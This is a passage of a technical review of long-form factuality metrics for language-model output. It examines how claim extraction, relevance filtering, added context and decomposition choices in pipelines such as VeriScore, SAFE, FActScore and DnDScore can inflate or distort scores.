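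When VeriScore extracts claims, it looks for those that describe a single event or state, together with the times, places and other modifiers needed to identify it. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, the claims must also be checkable against reliable external sources. The prompt excludes opinions, advice, instructions, hypotheticals, stories and personal experiences, so VeriScore may keep only part of a sentence. For example, one sentence says that the basketball player Kevin Garnett meant it when he said "you can't get your youth back", and that the sport's history might have been different had he played elsewhere. VeriScore extracts only the claim that Garnett said those words. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its primary measure for long texts, with GPT-5 running the pipeline.

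There is a strong case for leaving opinions out of the score. Song and colleagues show that SAFE extracts statements such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" from personal posts. A search engine can't confirm these statements, so they count as unsupported and lower the score of a text that may contain no errors. The choice to include or exclude them barely affects the scores of biographies but can determine most of the score for other kinds of text. In answers written by GPT-4, VeriScore extracted about two verifiable claims per sentence from biographies, about one per sentence from everyday chatbot conversations, and only three per hundred sentences from fiction.

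Excluding advice is riskier because advice can contain factual claims. If an extractor discards the whole sentence "Take vitamin C, because it cures colds", the claim that vitamin C cures colds is never checked. In areas such as medicine, much of what matters to readers may take this form.

### The dispute over relevance

SAFE's developers justified the relevance check with the example of a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and mentions that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues say they never saw this behaviour in their experiments. They ran SAFE on five texts and found that the check removed 11% of 211 claims. By their judgement, 58% of the removed claims were relevant, including one about when Castello Maniace in Sicily was built, in a reply to a question about beautiful castles. The other 42% were tautologies or not claims at all, and should not have been extracted.

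Five texts are a small sample, and Song and colleagues were promoting a rival method. The effect on the score depends on how many of the removed claims had support, which they don't report. If 70% of all 211 claims had support, then by the formula above, removing about 23 could raise the score by at most 9 points or lower it by at most 4.

Amatya and colleagues found a similar error rate in a different relevance filter, which they applied to VeriScore's claims. Compared with labels that two people agreed on, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Relevance seems hard for language models to judge, at least among the claims they remove.

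Systems do sometimes produce irrelevant material. Asked for a biography of John Estes, one system in the 2023 study described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences that were irrelevant in themselves, compared with about 1% for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because PerplexityAI often copied search results about something else. If Min and colleagues had left irrelevant facts out of the total, PerplexityAI's score would have risen by 14 points, from 71.5% to 85.4%, and the other two systems' scores by 6 or 7. Some of these facts were irrelevant only because they depended on an earlier error, but leaving them out would still have raised the score most for the system that most often wrote irrelevant sentences.

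Pipelines also differ in how they treat claims they judge irrelevant, so two papers could both describe their scores as "filtered for relevance" and mean quite different things. SAFE removes these claims from both the count of supported claims and the total. Amatya and colleagues appear to remove them only from the supported count, so a true but irrelevant claim counts as a failure. On general questions, the untrained model in their study made an average of 29.4 claims per response, of which 19.9 were supported and 15.9 were both supported and relevant. Dividing these averages gives 68% before filtering, 54% if the irrelevant claims stay in the total, and 63% if they are removed from it. Their reported precision fell by 13 points, which is much closer to the result of keeping the irrelevant claims in the total.

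### What the human comparison tested

Song and colleagues also asked three people to compare lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE. The raters read 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources that included biographies, history answers, stories and Reddit posts about personal conflicts. For each text, they chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They chose SAFE's list in only 26 of the 360 judgements, and found 19 of those hard to decide. All three agreed on 99 of the texts. They clearly preferred VeriScore's lists even for biographies, the kind of text for which SAFE's prompt was written.

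To save time and money, however, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check. The raters therefore saw subclaims that the complete pipeline might have removed, so their verdict doesn't measure how well the check works. They also judged the lists by VeriScore's own standard. The result is convincing evidence that VeriScore extracts fewer uncheckable statements, but it does not show that its score is closer to the factual precision of the text. The raters also complained that SAFE repeated itself, for instance by stating separately that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. VeriScore does not fully solve that problem, since Amatya and colleagues found that it also gives credit for repeated claims.

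### Separating justified exclusion from inflation

*Inflation* is a rise in the score that does not reflect the factual precision of the text. Leaving out opinions also raises the score, so we can't judge whether an exclusion is legitimate by the direction of the change. A better test is whether the statement falls outside what the score is meant to measure and someone can see this from the question and the text alone, before looking for evidence.

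Dropping "I am 1000% better" passes the test, but dropping "Babbage was a food critic" fails the first part because it is an ordinary factual claim, whatever the decomposer's reason for dropping it. Softening a claim also fails, because the text made the stronger claim. Dropping an irrelevant claim passes only if the score is explicitly limited to relevant claims, and even then readers need to know how many claims the pipeline removed. Otherwise, a biography of the wrong Estes could disappear from the results unnoticed.

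The second part rules out dropping claims because the search failed to settle them. When people checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 that the evidence did not settle. Counting the unsettled claims as unsupported, as VeriScore does, gives a score of 55%, while dropping them gives 95%. Many of the unsettled claims may well be true, so 55% could be much too low, but dropping them would raise the score most for a text full of obscure, made-up claims.

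The test can also show how much of a rise in the score is legitimate. Suppose a text yields 40 statements, 28 of them supported, for a score of 70%. A pipeline drops eight statements, two of them supported, and reports 26 out of 32, or 81%. Someone reads the eight and finds three unsupported opinions and five ordinary factual claims. Removing only the opinions gives 28 out of 37, or 76%. About half of the 11-point rise is therefore a legitimate correction, and the rest is inflation.

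## When restoring context raises the score

A verifier cannot check "He was a director" unless "he" is identified. Decontextualisation might rewrite this subclaim as "Quentin Tarantino, the American filmmaker, was a director". A verifier can check this version, but it is less atomic because it adds the claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. If the added claim is wrong, the verifier may reject a subclaim that was true.

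Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025), in *DNDSCORE*, examine how splitting and adding context affect each other. Their main example is a made-up biography that has Tarantino born in 1902 and calls him "one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". The decade is the only error in that sentence, but its score depends heavily on when the pipeline adds context:

| Procedure | Accepted | Rejected | Score |
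|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he was highly influential in directing | He worked in 1930s cinema | 67% |
| Split, then add context | None | Influential 1930s director; worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director; highly influential in directing in the 1930s | 0% |
| Add context, then split | American filmmaker; influential director; highly influential in directing | Worked in 1930s cinema | 75% |

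The verdicts come from a diagram in the paper, and the percentages are calculated from them. Adding context after splitting copies the wrong decade into every subclaim, so one mistake counts three times and even the true statement that Tarantino was a director becomes false. Adding context before splitting raises the score instead. It inserts "an American filmmaker" into the sentence, and the decomposer turns this into a separate subclaim. That fact is already in the biography's opening sentence, so each later sentence that receives the same description adds another easy true subclaim, which raises the score as any other repetition would.

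Wanner and colleagues propose DnDScore, named for decomposition and decontextualisation, to avoid both faults. The verifier receives the short subclaim with a longer version that supplies the context, but judges only the short one. In the Tarantino example, it would accept two of the three original subclaims.

### From 33% to 61.5% on the same biographies

To measure the effect, Wanner and colleagues reused the biographies by 12 language models from the earlier comparison of decomposers. They split the biographies with the R-ND prompt and used a small LLaMA model to verify the results against each person's Wikipedia page.

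| Subclaims | Context shown to the verifier | Subclaims per biography | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | None | 43.5 | 33.00% |
| Split, then rewritten with context | None | 43.5 | 45.97% |
| Sentence rewritten with context, then split | None | 45.5 | 44.60% |
| Split only | Original sentence | 43.5 | 41.53% |
| Split only | Rewritten subclaim | 43.5 | 46.44% |
| Sentence rewritten with context, then split | Rewritten sentence | 45.5 | 61.51% |

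The highest score is 28.5 points above the lowest, whereas the choice between sensible splitting prompts had moved the average by only 2.3 points.

Repetition explains little of the rise. Rewriting sentences before splitting them adds only two subclaims per biography. If both were true and nothing else changed, the score would rise from 33% to about 36%. A filter that removes duplicates lowered the top score only to 59.18%, although it left several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper" in one biography. Adding context first may also produce a better list of subclaims. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared several methods with human-written lists for 635 sentences, and rewriting each sentence before splitting it gave the closest match. But most of the rise must come from changed verdicts, and these can be wrong even when the list is good.

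Wanner and colleagues counted these changes for a prompt that splits text into short subclaims and rewrites them in a single step. The subclaims scored 35.92% alone and 51.60% when the verifier was also given the rewritten versions. Of all the verdicts, 16.50% changed from false to true and 0.48% from true to false.

The scores do not rise equally for all 12 models. In the highest-scoring combination, ChatGPT falls from second place to fourth, behind Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT, and GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 65B shrinks from 7.1 points to 0.4. The paper nevertheless describes the ranking as consistent.

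### Which changes were correct

In several of the paper's examples, restoring context clearly improved the verdict. The verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" until "she" was identified as Susan Sarandon. It rejected "A bit can be abbreviated", from an answer about computing, until the context included the fact that a bit is a unit of information. Context also exposed some errors. The verifier accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" but rejected it once the sitcom was identified as *The Matt Payne Show*, in which Perry did not appear.

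In another example, the added context was wrong. The subclaim "He began his wrestling career" was true of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but the rewritten version called him by another wrestler's real name, so the verifier rejected that version. DnDScore accepted the short subclaim despite the faulty context, as intended.

One supposed success is more doubtful. The verifier first rejected "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family", which is true, then accepted a longer version that called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. Daniel is married to Carl Philip's sister, Crown Princess Victoria. A verifier that requires support for the whole claim should have rejected the longer version. This one may have accepted it because of the familiar names, without checking how the two men are related.

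The Sarandon example also reveals a weakness in the verifier. FActScore's instruction to the verifier names the subject of the biography, and the evidence comes from that person's page, so a better model could have worked out who "she" was. When the verifier judged the rewritten subclaims directly, nearly half of the verdict changes from false to true involved replacing a pronoun. A stronger verifier might therefore gain much less from added context.

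### The missing comparison with human labels

The first version of the paper (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, December 2024) did not compare any verdicts with human labels. The published version adds a check of 100 cases in which adding context had reversed the verdict. A human annotator agreed with the verdict on the short subclaim in 16% of cases, with the verdict on the rewritten subclaim in 77%, and with DnDScore in 76%.

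This is good evidence that context helps when the two verdicts differ, at least in the texts the annotator read. But all 100 cases came from answers to questions on a Reddit forum, and none from the biographies. The sample also leaves out every verdict that stayed the same, so it cannot show whether the total score is correct. Wanner and colleagues identify only one way DnDScore could introduce errors, which is by accepting a subclaim whose added context is false. They overlook the possibility that some of the many changes from false to true are mistakes.

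In 2023, Min and colleagues had people label InstructGPT biographies of other individuals, chosen in a similar way, and obtained a score of 42.5%. In the new experiment, InstructGPT scores 40.1% with splitting only, 57.0% with context added afterwards and 70.2% with the highest-scoring combination. Missing context cannot explain the lower human score, because the labelers knew whose biography they were reading. The treatment of irrelevant facts cannot explain it either, because leaving them out would raise the score only to about 49%. The comparison is rough, since the biographies cover different individuals and were split differently, but 70.2% is almost certainly too high for InstructGPT.

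More accurate verdicts can produce a less accurate score. Suppose 42 of 100 subclaims are true, and a verifier wrongly rejects 15 true ones and wrongly accepts 15 false ones. It reports 42%, which is correct, even though 30 verdicts are wrong. If context corrects 12 of the wrong rejections and changes nothing else, only 18 verdicts are wrong, but the score rises to 54%. Something similar may have happened here, because Min and colleagues found that the LLaMA-based checker's errors were not strongly biased toward accepting or rejecting claims.

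The context may also cause the verifier to accept false claims. When DnDScore checks whether Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema, the context can be a sentence from the biography saying he did, which a small model could mistake for evidence. Consistent with this, showing the verifier the original sentence raised the score by 8.5 points, even though that sentence often still contains an unexplained "he" or "she". Wanner and colleagues could have tested for this by giving the verifier subclaims known to be false, with and without the sentences they came from.

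A change in the verifier could also have raised the score. For the ordinary FActScore runs, Wanner and colleagues combined the LLaMA model with a second, statistical test and accepted a subclaim only if it passed both. They describe DnDScore's verifier only as the same LLaMA model, so it is unclear whether the second test still applied. In the 2023 study, dropping that test raised InstructGPT's score from 41.1% to 56.6%, about as much as adding context did here. A verifier change could not explain the rise from 33.00% to 45.97%, because both of those runs used the ordinary FActScore verifier.

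We therefore cannot say which average is correct. The 33.00% probably reflects many wrong rejections, but that does not make 61.51% a better estimate.

### Two people with the same name

Context should lower the score when a text mixes up two people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by the model Llama-2-13b-chat. The biography gives his birth year as 1936, which belongs to a swimmer, and his death year as 1970, which belongs to a man known for American football. A reader would assume that the paragraph describes one person, but no such person existed. The paragraph still scores 100% because each subclaim has support somewhere in Wikipedia.

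Whether the verifier catches these errors depends on where it searches. FActScore's automatic version would catch many of them because it searches only the subject's page. A pipeline that searches the web separately for each subclaim is more likely to miss them, because it may find a page about the wrong Hanley.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, has three steps after splitting:

1. Group the subclaims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
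2. For each group, find the real person whose Wikipedia page best matches it.
3. Check every subclaim in the group against that page only.

In the Hanley paragraph, all the subclaims form one group, so the page about the swimmer can support the birth date but not the date of death. The method does not penalise a text for discussing several people with the same name, as long as it makes clear who is who.

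To test it, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models passages retrieved for each name, often about more than one of these people, and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 points |
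| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 points |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 points |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which produces a high FActScore, while Tulu was better at not mixing up the people. The differences show that a text can consist entirely of supported subclaims and still give a false account of someone's life. They don't show how often models mix people up in ordinary use, because the names and passages made confusion unusually likely.

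The automatic version of D-FActScore gave the same ranking as the human annotators, but its scores were 4 to 8 points too high. It gave Llama 86.4%, so it missed about half of the problem the annotators had found. Grouping by person also does not catch other false combinations. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, where both facts are true but the causal link is false.

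### How much context is enough

If too little context allows mix-ups and too much makes claims harder to support, a pipeline needs a rule for how much to add. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose two criteria for the rewritten claim. It must mean the same on its own as the original did in context. Among the versions that do, it should be the one that the most documents would fully support. They call such a claim a molecular fact.

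For example, a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships needs to specify which Ann Jansson. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough. If the claim also included her date of birth and her club, a document about the right person could fail to support it just because it didn't mention her date of birth.

Gunjal and Durrett's method first prompts GPT-4 Turbo to recall whether several people or things share the same name. If so, it adds a distinguishing detail, such as a profession, to the claim. They compared this method with a simple instruction to add context and with SAFE's rewriting step on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. The verifier had to match the human annotators' verdict and find support on the right person's page.

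| Method | Correct overall | Correct on supported claims | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Simple instruction | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| SAFE's rewriting step | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

All three methods improved the results, but the verifier still accepted most of the unsupported claims. Their error rates imply that context lowered the factuality score. The verifier would have reported a score of about 95% without context and 89% with molecular facts. The lower score was more accurate, because the annotators had labelled about 84% of the claims as supported.

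The opposite effect in the DnDScore experiment probably has to do with the evidence. Gunjal and Durrett's verifier received pages about several people with the same name, so the wrong page could easily support a vague claim. Wanner and colleagues gave their verifier only the right person's page, and the main risk was that it would fail to connect "she" with the subject.

The simple instruction has the highest overall accuracy, but it often adds more than necessary. When Gunjal and Durrett checked 25 claims by hand, they found that it had added too much to 14, compared with 6 for molecular facts and none for SAFE. But SAFE left 19 claims ambiguous, and molecular facts only 6. The sample is very small, but it illustrates the trade-off between adding too much and leaving claims ambiguous. In a separate test on ChatGPT's answers to a range of questions, they estimated that 1.7% to 9.6% of rewritten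 claims, depending on the method, contained unnecessary additions that could cause a wrong rejection. One rewrite changed "The album was released in 2018" to say that the *compilation* album was released in 2018, so evidence that confirmed the date but not the type of album no longer supported the claim.

*TriQua*, from August 2026, keeps the context but scores it separately, as qualifiers attached to a core fact. In the earlier example about France's population, the year would be a qualifier. The verifier reads the whole fact at once and marks the parts that are wrong. The pipeline counts identical units only once so that repeated context doesn't inflate the score. For example, if a text says that Ronaldo won two competitions while playing for Corinthians, the club may appear as a qualifier on both wins, but it counts only once.

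Both features brought the scores closer to human ones on ChatGPT's biographies from 2023. With five language models running the pipeline, TriQua's average error per biography was 7.9 to 8.5 points. Scoring each fact as a whole, with all its qualifiers, raised the error to 9.2 to 10.1 points, and counting repeated units separately raised it to 8.2 to 8.8. VeriScore's error was 8.7 to 9.0 points. The improvement is modest, and the test used only the Wikipedia article about the right person, so it did not measure how well TriQua handles two people with the same name.

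## How to judge the step that splits text into claims

A factuality score does not show whether the decomposer split the text well, so researchers also examine the subclaims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* evaluates them on three properties. *Coverage* is how much of what the text claims appears in the subclaims, *coherence* is whether each subclaim states only what the text states, and *atomicity* is how close each subclaim comes to containing a single piece of information.

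A decomposer can achieve any two of these and fail on the third. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". Leaving aside "iconic", which is an opinion, here are four possible splits:

| Subclaims about the flag | Coverage | Coherence | Atomicity |
|---|---|---|---|
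| 50 stars | Poor | Good | Good |
| 50 stars; 13 stripes; the stars stand for the states | Good | Poor | Good |
| 50 stars and 13 stripes | Good | Good | Poor |
| 50 stars; 13 stripes | Good | Good | Good |

The claim about the states is true, but adding it is still a mistake, because the text generator would get credit for something it never wrote. A decomposer can also hide an error by correcting it, which would let the text score well despite the error. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a decomposer that rewrites a false claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty as a true one.

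### DecompScore

Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore to compare decomposers. As in FActScore, a language model checks each subclaim, but it checks against the sentence the subclaim came from instead of Wikipedia. DecompScore is the average number of subclaims per passage that pass this check. A decomposer that covers more of the text and splits it more finely produces more subclaims, and any it invents should not count.

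| Decomposer | DecompScore | Subclaims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| R-ND prompt | 42.3 | 96.0% |
| FActScore prompt, variant | 33.4 | 96.5% |
| Chen prompt | 32.1 | 97.2% |
| FActScore prompt | 31.7 | 97.2% |
| PredPatt | 29.2 | 86.0% |
| CoNLL-U prompt | 27.1 | 93.9% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.0 | 98.1% |

The R-ND prompt, which Wanner and colleagues designed themselves, performs best by a wide margin. It limits each subclaim to one property or relation and treats events as things that can have properties. It therefore splits "He graduated from the United States Military Academy in 1952" into two subclaims, that he graduated from the academy and that his graduation took place in 1952. If only the year is wrong, only the second subclaim is false.

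The prompt illustrates this rule with 21 sentences that Wanner and colleagues split by hand. These examples also encourage subclaims that contain very little information, such as "Miller has been described", "He has music", and one stating that the astronaut Michael Collins was born before he took part in the Apollo 11 mission. Another subclaim gives the release year of the film *Parasite* as 2009, although the original sentence has 2019, so even careful people make coherence errors.

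### A higher DecompScore is not always better either

As with factuality scores, a higher DecompScore is not always better. Huang points out that a decomposer can get a very high DecompScore by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claims. Stating every subclaim twice would double the score without covering anything new.

Some of the R-ND prompt's lead may come from repetition of this kind. In the later DnDScore paper, Wanner and colleagues used a filter to remove redundant and uninformative subclaims, and the R-ND prompt's average fell from 43.48 to 23.97 subclaims per biography. The filter can make mistakes, so 23.97 may not be the right number. They did not filter the FActScore prompt's subclaims, which also contain repetition, so we can't tell how much of the lead would remain if both were filtered.

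A split can also produce many subclaims and still omit information. Wanner and colleagues show how different prompts split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, which also says that he left a rich legacy of films that "captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers alike". The R-ND prompt produces eight subclaims but omits that the legacy is rich, that the films captivate filmmakers and that they inspire audiences. The CoNLL-U prompt keeps all of this in five subclaims, some of which combine several pieces of information. DecompScore would give the less complete split the higher score on this sentence, eight against five.

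DecompScore also ranks PredPatt above the CoNLL-U and WiCE prompts, although 14% of PredPatt's subclaims fail the check. DecompScore varies mostly with the number of subclaims, which ranges from 20 to 43, and much less with the share that pass. This weakens one piece of evidence for DecompScore. Wanner and colleagues repeated the check with a different kind of model, one trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the two counts of passing subclaims had a correlation of 0.998. When nearly all subclaims pass both checks, the counts will correlate closely even if the two models fail different ones. Metropolitansky and Larson tried this second model in two configurations on 80 claims from other decomposers, and its labels differed from theirs on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in the other.

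Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal DecompScore for a passage, and they recommend reading actual splits as well as using the score. That is reasonable, but it means the choice between decomposers still depends partly on judgement.

The two papers also use the name DecompScore for different quantities. The DnDScore paper defines it as an average number of subclaims but reports it as a percentage, 95.69% for the R-ND prompt. That percentage is the share of subclaims that pass the check, which measures only coherence. Ranked by that share, the WiCE prompt would have come first in the 2024 comparison and the R-ND prompt fifth.

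### Filtering out incoherent subclaims

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every subclaim that the original sentence does not support. Doing so raised the factuality score in 80 of 84 combinations of text generator and decomposer. This is legitimate in principle under the test for exclusions described earlier, because the text never made the discarded subclaims.

But the filter cannot restore anything that the decomposer left out. Suppose a text makes four claims, one of them false, and the decomposer corrects the false one, as in the Flaherty example. The text's factual precision is 75%, but without the filter the pipeline reports 100%. The filter discards the corrected claim because the text does not support it. This leaves three true claims, so the score is still 100%, and the coherence error has become a coverage error.

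Nor does the whole rise come from better coherence. With the WiCE prompt, filtering raises the average score from 33.0% to 37.2% while removing only 0.2 of the 20.2 subclaims per biography. Even if Wikipedia supported none of the removed subclaims, the score of an ordinary passage would rise only to

33.0% × 20.2 ÷ 20.0 = 33.3%

The data include refusals, which probably explain much of the difference. A refusal normally scores 0%, but if the filter removes its one or two subclaims, nothing is left to score and the response may drop out of the average. This is an inference, since the paper does not explain how it treated empty responses, but the scores are consistent with it. ChatGPT's score with the WiCE prompt rises from 51.4% to 60.2%, as it would if about 15% of its responses had scored zero and were then dropped. ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts in the 2023 human study. InstructGPT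 declined almost none, and its score here rises by only 0.4 points.

Alpaca 13B answered nearly every prompt, but its score still rose from 35.1% to 40.2%. This is probably because the filtered scores omit the length penalty, as with Alpaca 65B. Most of the improvement for both ChatGPT and Alpaca 13B has little to do with incoherent subclaims.

### Measuring omissions directly

Metropolitansky and Larson measure coverage by dividing each sentence into pieces of information, which they call elements. They label each element as verifiable or unverifiable and then check whether the extracted claims include it. Suppose one method extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", while another extracts the exact numbers of stars and stripes. Both methods would score the same on a simpler test that only checks whether a method found any claim in the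 sentence. Checking each element shows that the first method missed both numbers and included an opinion.

They also check whether the text supports each claim, but they deliberately leave out atomicity because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly contains two claims, but one could keep splitting until reaching "California exists".

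They used this framework to compare their extraction method, Claimify, with three others on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify first removes unverifiable content from each sentence. It then resolves any ambiguity, discarding the sentence if the context doesn't make the meaning clear, and splits what is left into claims. In the table, DnD is the DnDScore paper's prompt, which splits text and adds context in one step.

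| Method | Claims | Supported by the text | Verifiable elements included | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore has the best coherence and by far the worst coverage, missing 44% of the verifiable elements. Missing that many could change a factuality score a lot. If a text has 100 verifiable elements, 70 of them true, and a pipeline checks only 56, the score could range from 46% (26 out of 56), if all the missing elements are true, to 100%, if they include all 30 false ones.

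The results also show the problem with counting supported claims. SAFE produces about 22,000 claims that the text supports and Claimify about 12,300, but both cover the same share of the verifiable content. SAFE's extra claims must therefore be repetitions, finer splits or statements that nobody can check.

Metropolitansky and Larson designed both the test and the winning method, and GPT-4o did both the extraction and the grading. But they also reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. VeriScore's coverage may be low partly because it uses a stricter definition of "verifiable". However, it also extracted nothing from 32% of the sentences that human annotators had labelled as containing a factual claim, so GPT-4o's grading doesn't fully explain the omissions.

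Other decomposers lose much less. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. They judged 409 faithful to the response and found three claims missing. The sample is small and consists of biographies and similar factual texts, where nearly every sentence is checkable. A reader looking for missing claims may also overlook a missing detail that an element-by-element check would catch, such as the number of stars on the flag.

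### Penalising repetition

Huang proposes three measures to use together, partly in response to DecompScore. Completeness is a model's estimate of the probability that the subclaims, taken together, cover the original claim. Correctness is the share of subclaims that the original supports. The third, semantic entropy, measures variety. A model groups subclaims together if one follows from another, and the entropy is

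−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of subclaims in group C. Four unrelated subclaims form four groups and score 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If three of the four are versions of the same claim, the score is 0.56. A decomposer that returns the sentence unsplit scores 0, although it would do very well on completeness and correctness.

Entropy and correctness need to be judged together. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, had by far the highest entropy in Huang's comparison, at 2.62, but the original supported only 11% of its subclaims. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, had an entropy of 0.32 and 95% correctness.

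Huang trained a model to calculate the measures, and its accuracy is uncertain outside the data it learned from. It was right 99% of the time on test examples built in the same way as its training data, but only 83% and 72% on two standard collections of sentence pairs, where the best existing models reached about 95% and 94%. The incorrect subclaims in its training data were mostly statements taken from elsewhere in the same text, which are easier to spot than a single date that a decomposer has changed.

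*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) adds a check that every name, date and number in the sentence appears in at least one subclaim. This would catch a lost date, though it can also penalise a harmless rewording. The paper measures the quality of a split by its similarity to a reference split. Replacing a measure based on shared words with one based on meaning raised the results by 15 to 32 points, and the paper describes the new measure as outperforming the old one. But the splits were the same, so the rise alone shows only that the new measure gives higher scores. The old scores were probably too low, because a measure based on shared words scores paraphrases poorly. But a measure based on meaning may score a subclaim with the wrong year too highly.

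### Judging a split by the final verdict

Another way to judge a decomposer is to test whether its subclaims lead to more accurate verdicts. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) gave several verifiers the same texts both whole and split into subclaims, then combined the subclaim results into one verdict per text. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing gives 50%.

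| Verifier and texts | Unsplit | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, the FActScore split slightly improves AlignScore, the weaker verifier, but makes MiniCheck nine points worse. AlignScore's gain is not very convincing, because there were only 382 claims and AlignScore barely beats guessing with or without the split. MiniCheck's larger loss is stronger evidence.

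Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(whole) be the verifier's accuracy on the whole text and A(parts) its accuracy on the simpler subclaims. Let e be the error rate from searching for evidence once, and E the combined error rate from splitting the text and searching for each part. Splitting helps if

A(parts) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

As an invented example, suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. For a weak verifier that judges 60% of whole texts and 80% of parts correctly, splitting raises accuracy from 57% to 68%. For a strong verifier that judges 88% of whole texts and 92% of parts correctly, splitting lowers accuracy from 84% to 78%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error rates separately, so the formula can explain the results but not predict them.

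An experiment with texts of different lengths supports the explanation. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o split passages of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of subclaims. They scored the verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For five-sentence passages, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four subclaims, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

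Huang found something similar with a decomposer trained to do well on completeness, correctness and entropy. All seven verifiers were less accurate when they checked its splits than when they checked the claims whole. The best verifier's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.4%.

### Fitting the split to the verifier

If different verifiers work best with different splits, a developer could train the decomposer to suit the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small model that decides whether to split each claim further. The paper found that one LLaMA-based verifier was most confident when each subclaim contained two pieces of information, not one.

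The small model learns from a reward equal to the change in the verifier's confidence after a split, where

confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

Lu and colleagues used confidence because the new subclaims had no labels, and found that it correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). Their method raised average confidence by 0.07 and accuracy by 0.12, both on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with existing decomposers, including the FActScore, WiCE and R-ND prompts.

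The weakness of this reward is that it is as high when the verifier is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. If a split softens "Babbage was French" to "Babbage was European", the verifier will probably become more confident, and the reward will rise even though the subclaim no longer contains the error. The risk is limited here because the small model only chooses when to split, while a separate language model writes the subclaims. Training that language model on the same reward would give it more room to learn to soften claims.

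### When the two standards conflict

The two standards often agree. Invented claims and unexplained pronouns are faults in a split, and they also lead to wrong verdicts. When Hu and colleagues had a model find and correct such faults in its own splits, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the FActScore split rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

They conflict mainly because a single verdict requires less information than a percentage. For example, suppose a sentence calls Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A decomposer that extracts only "Babbage was French" still leads to the correct verdict, because the sentence as a whole is false. But it omits three of the four claims, so the factuality score is 0% when it should be 50%.

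Splitting a text into finer subclaims can also make the overall verdict less accurate while leaving the percentage of supported subclaims nearly correct. Both Lu and colleagues and Huang accept a text only if every subclaim has support. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true subclaims, independently. It will reject a completely accurate sentence 10% of the time if it is split into two subclaims and 34% of the time if it is split into eight. The average percentage of supported subclaims is 95% in both cases. An experiment that judges decomposers by such verdicts would therefore favour the coarser split, although the finer one makes the factuality score no less accurate.

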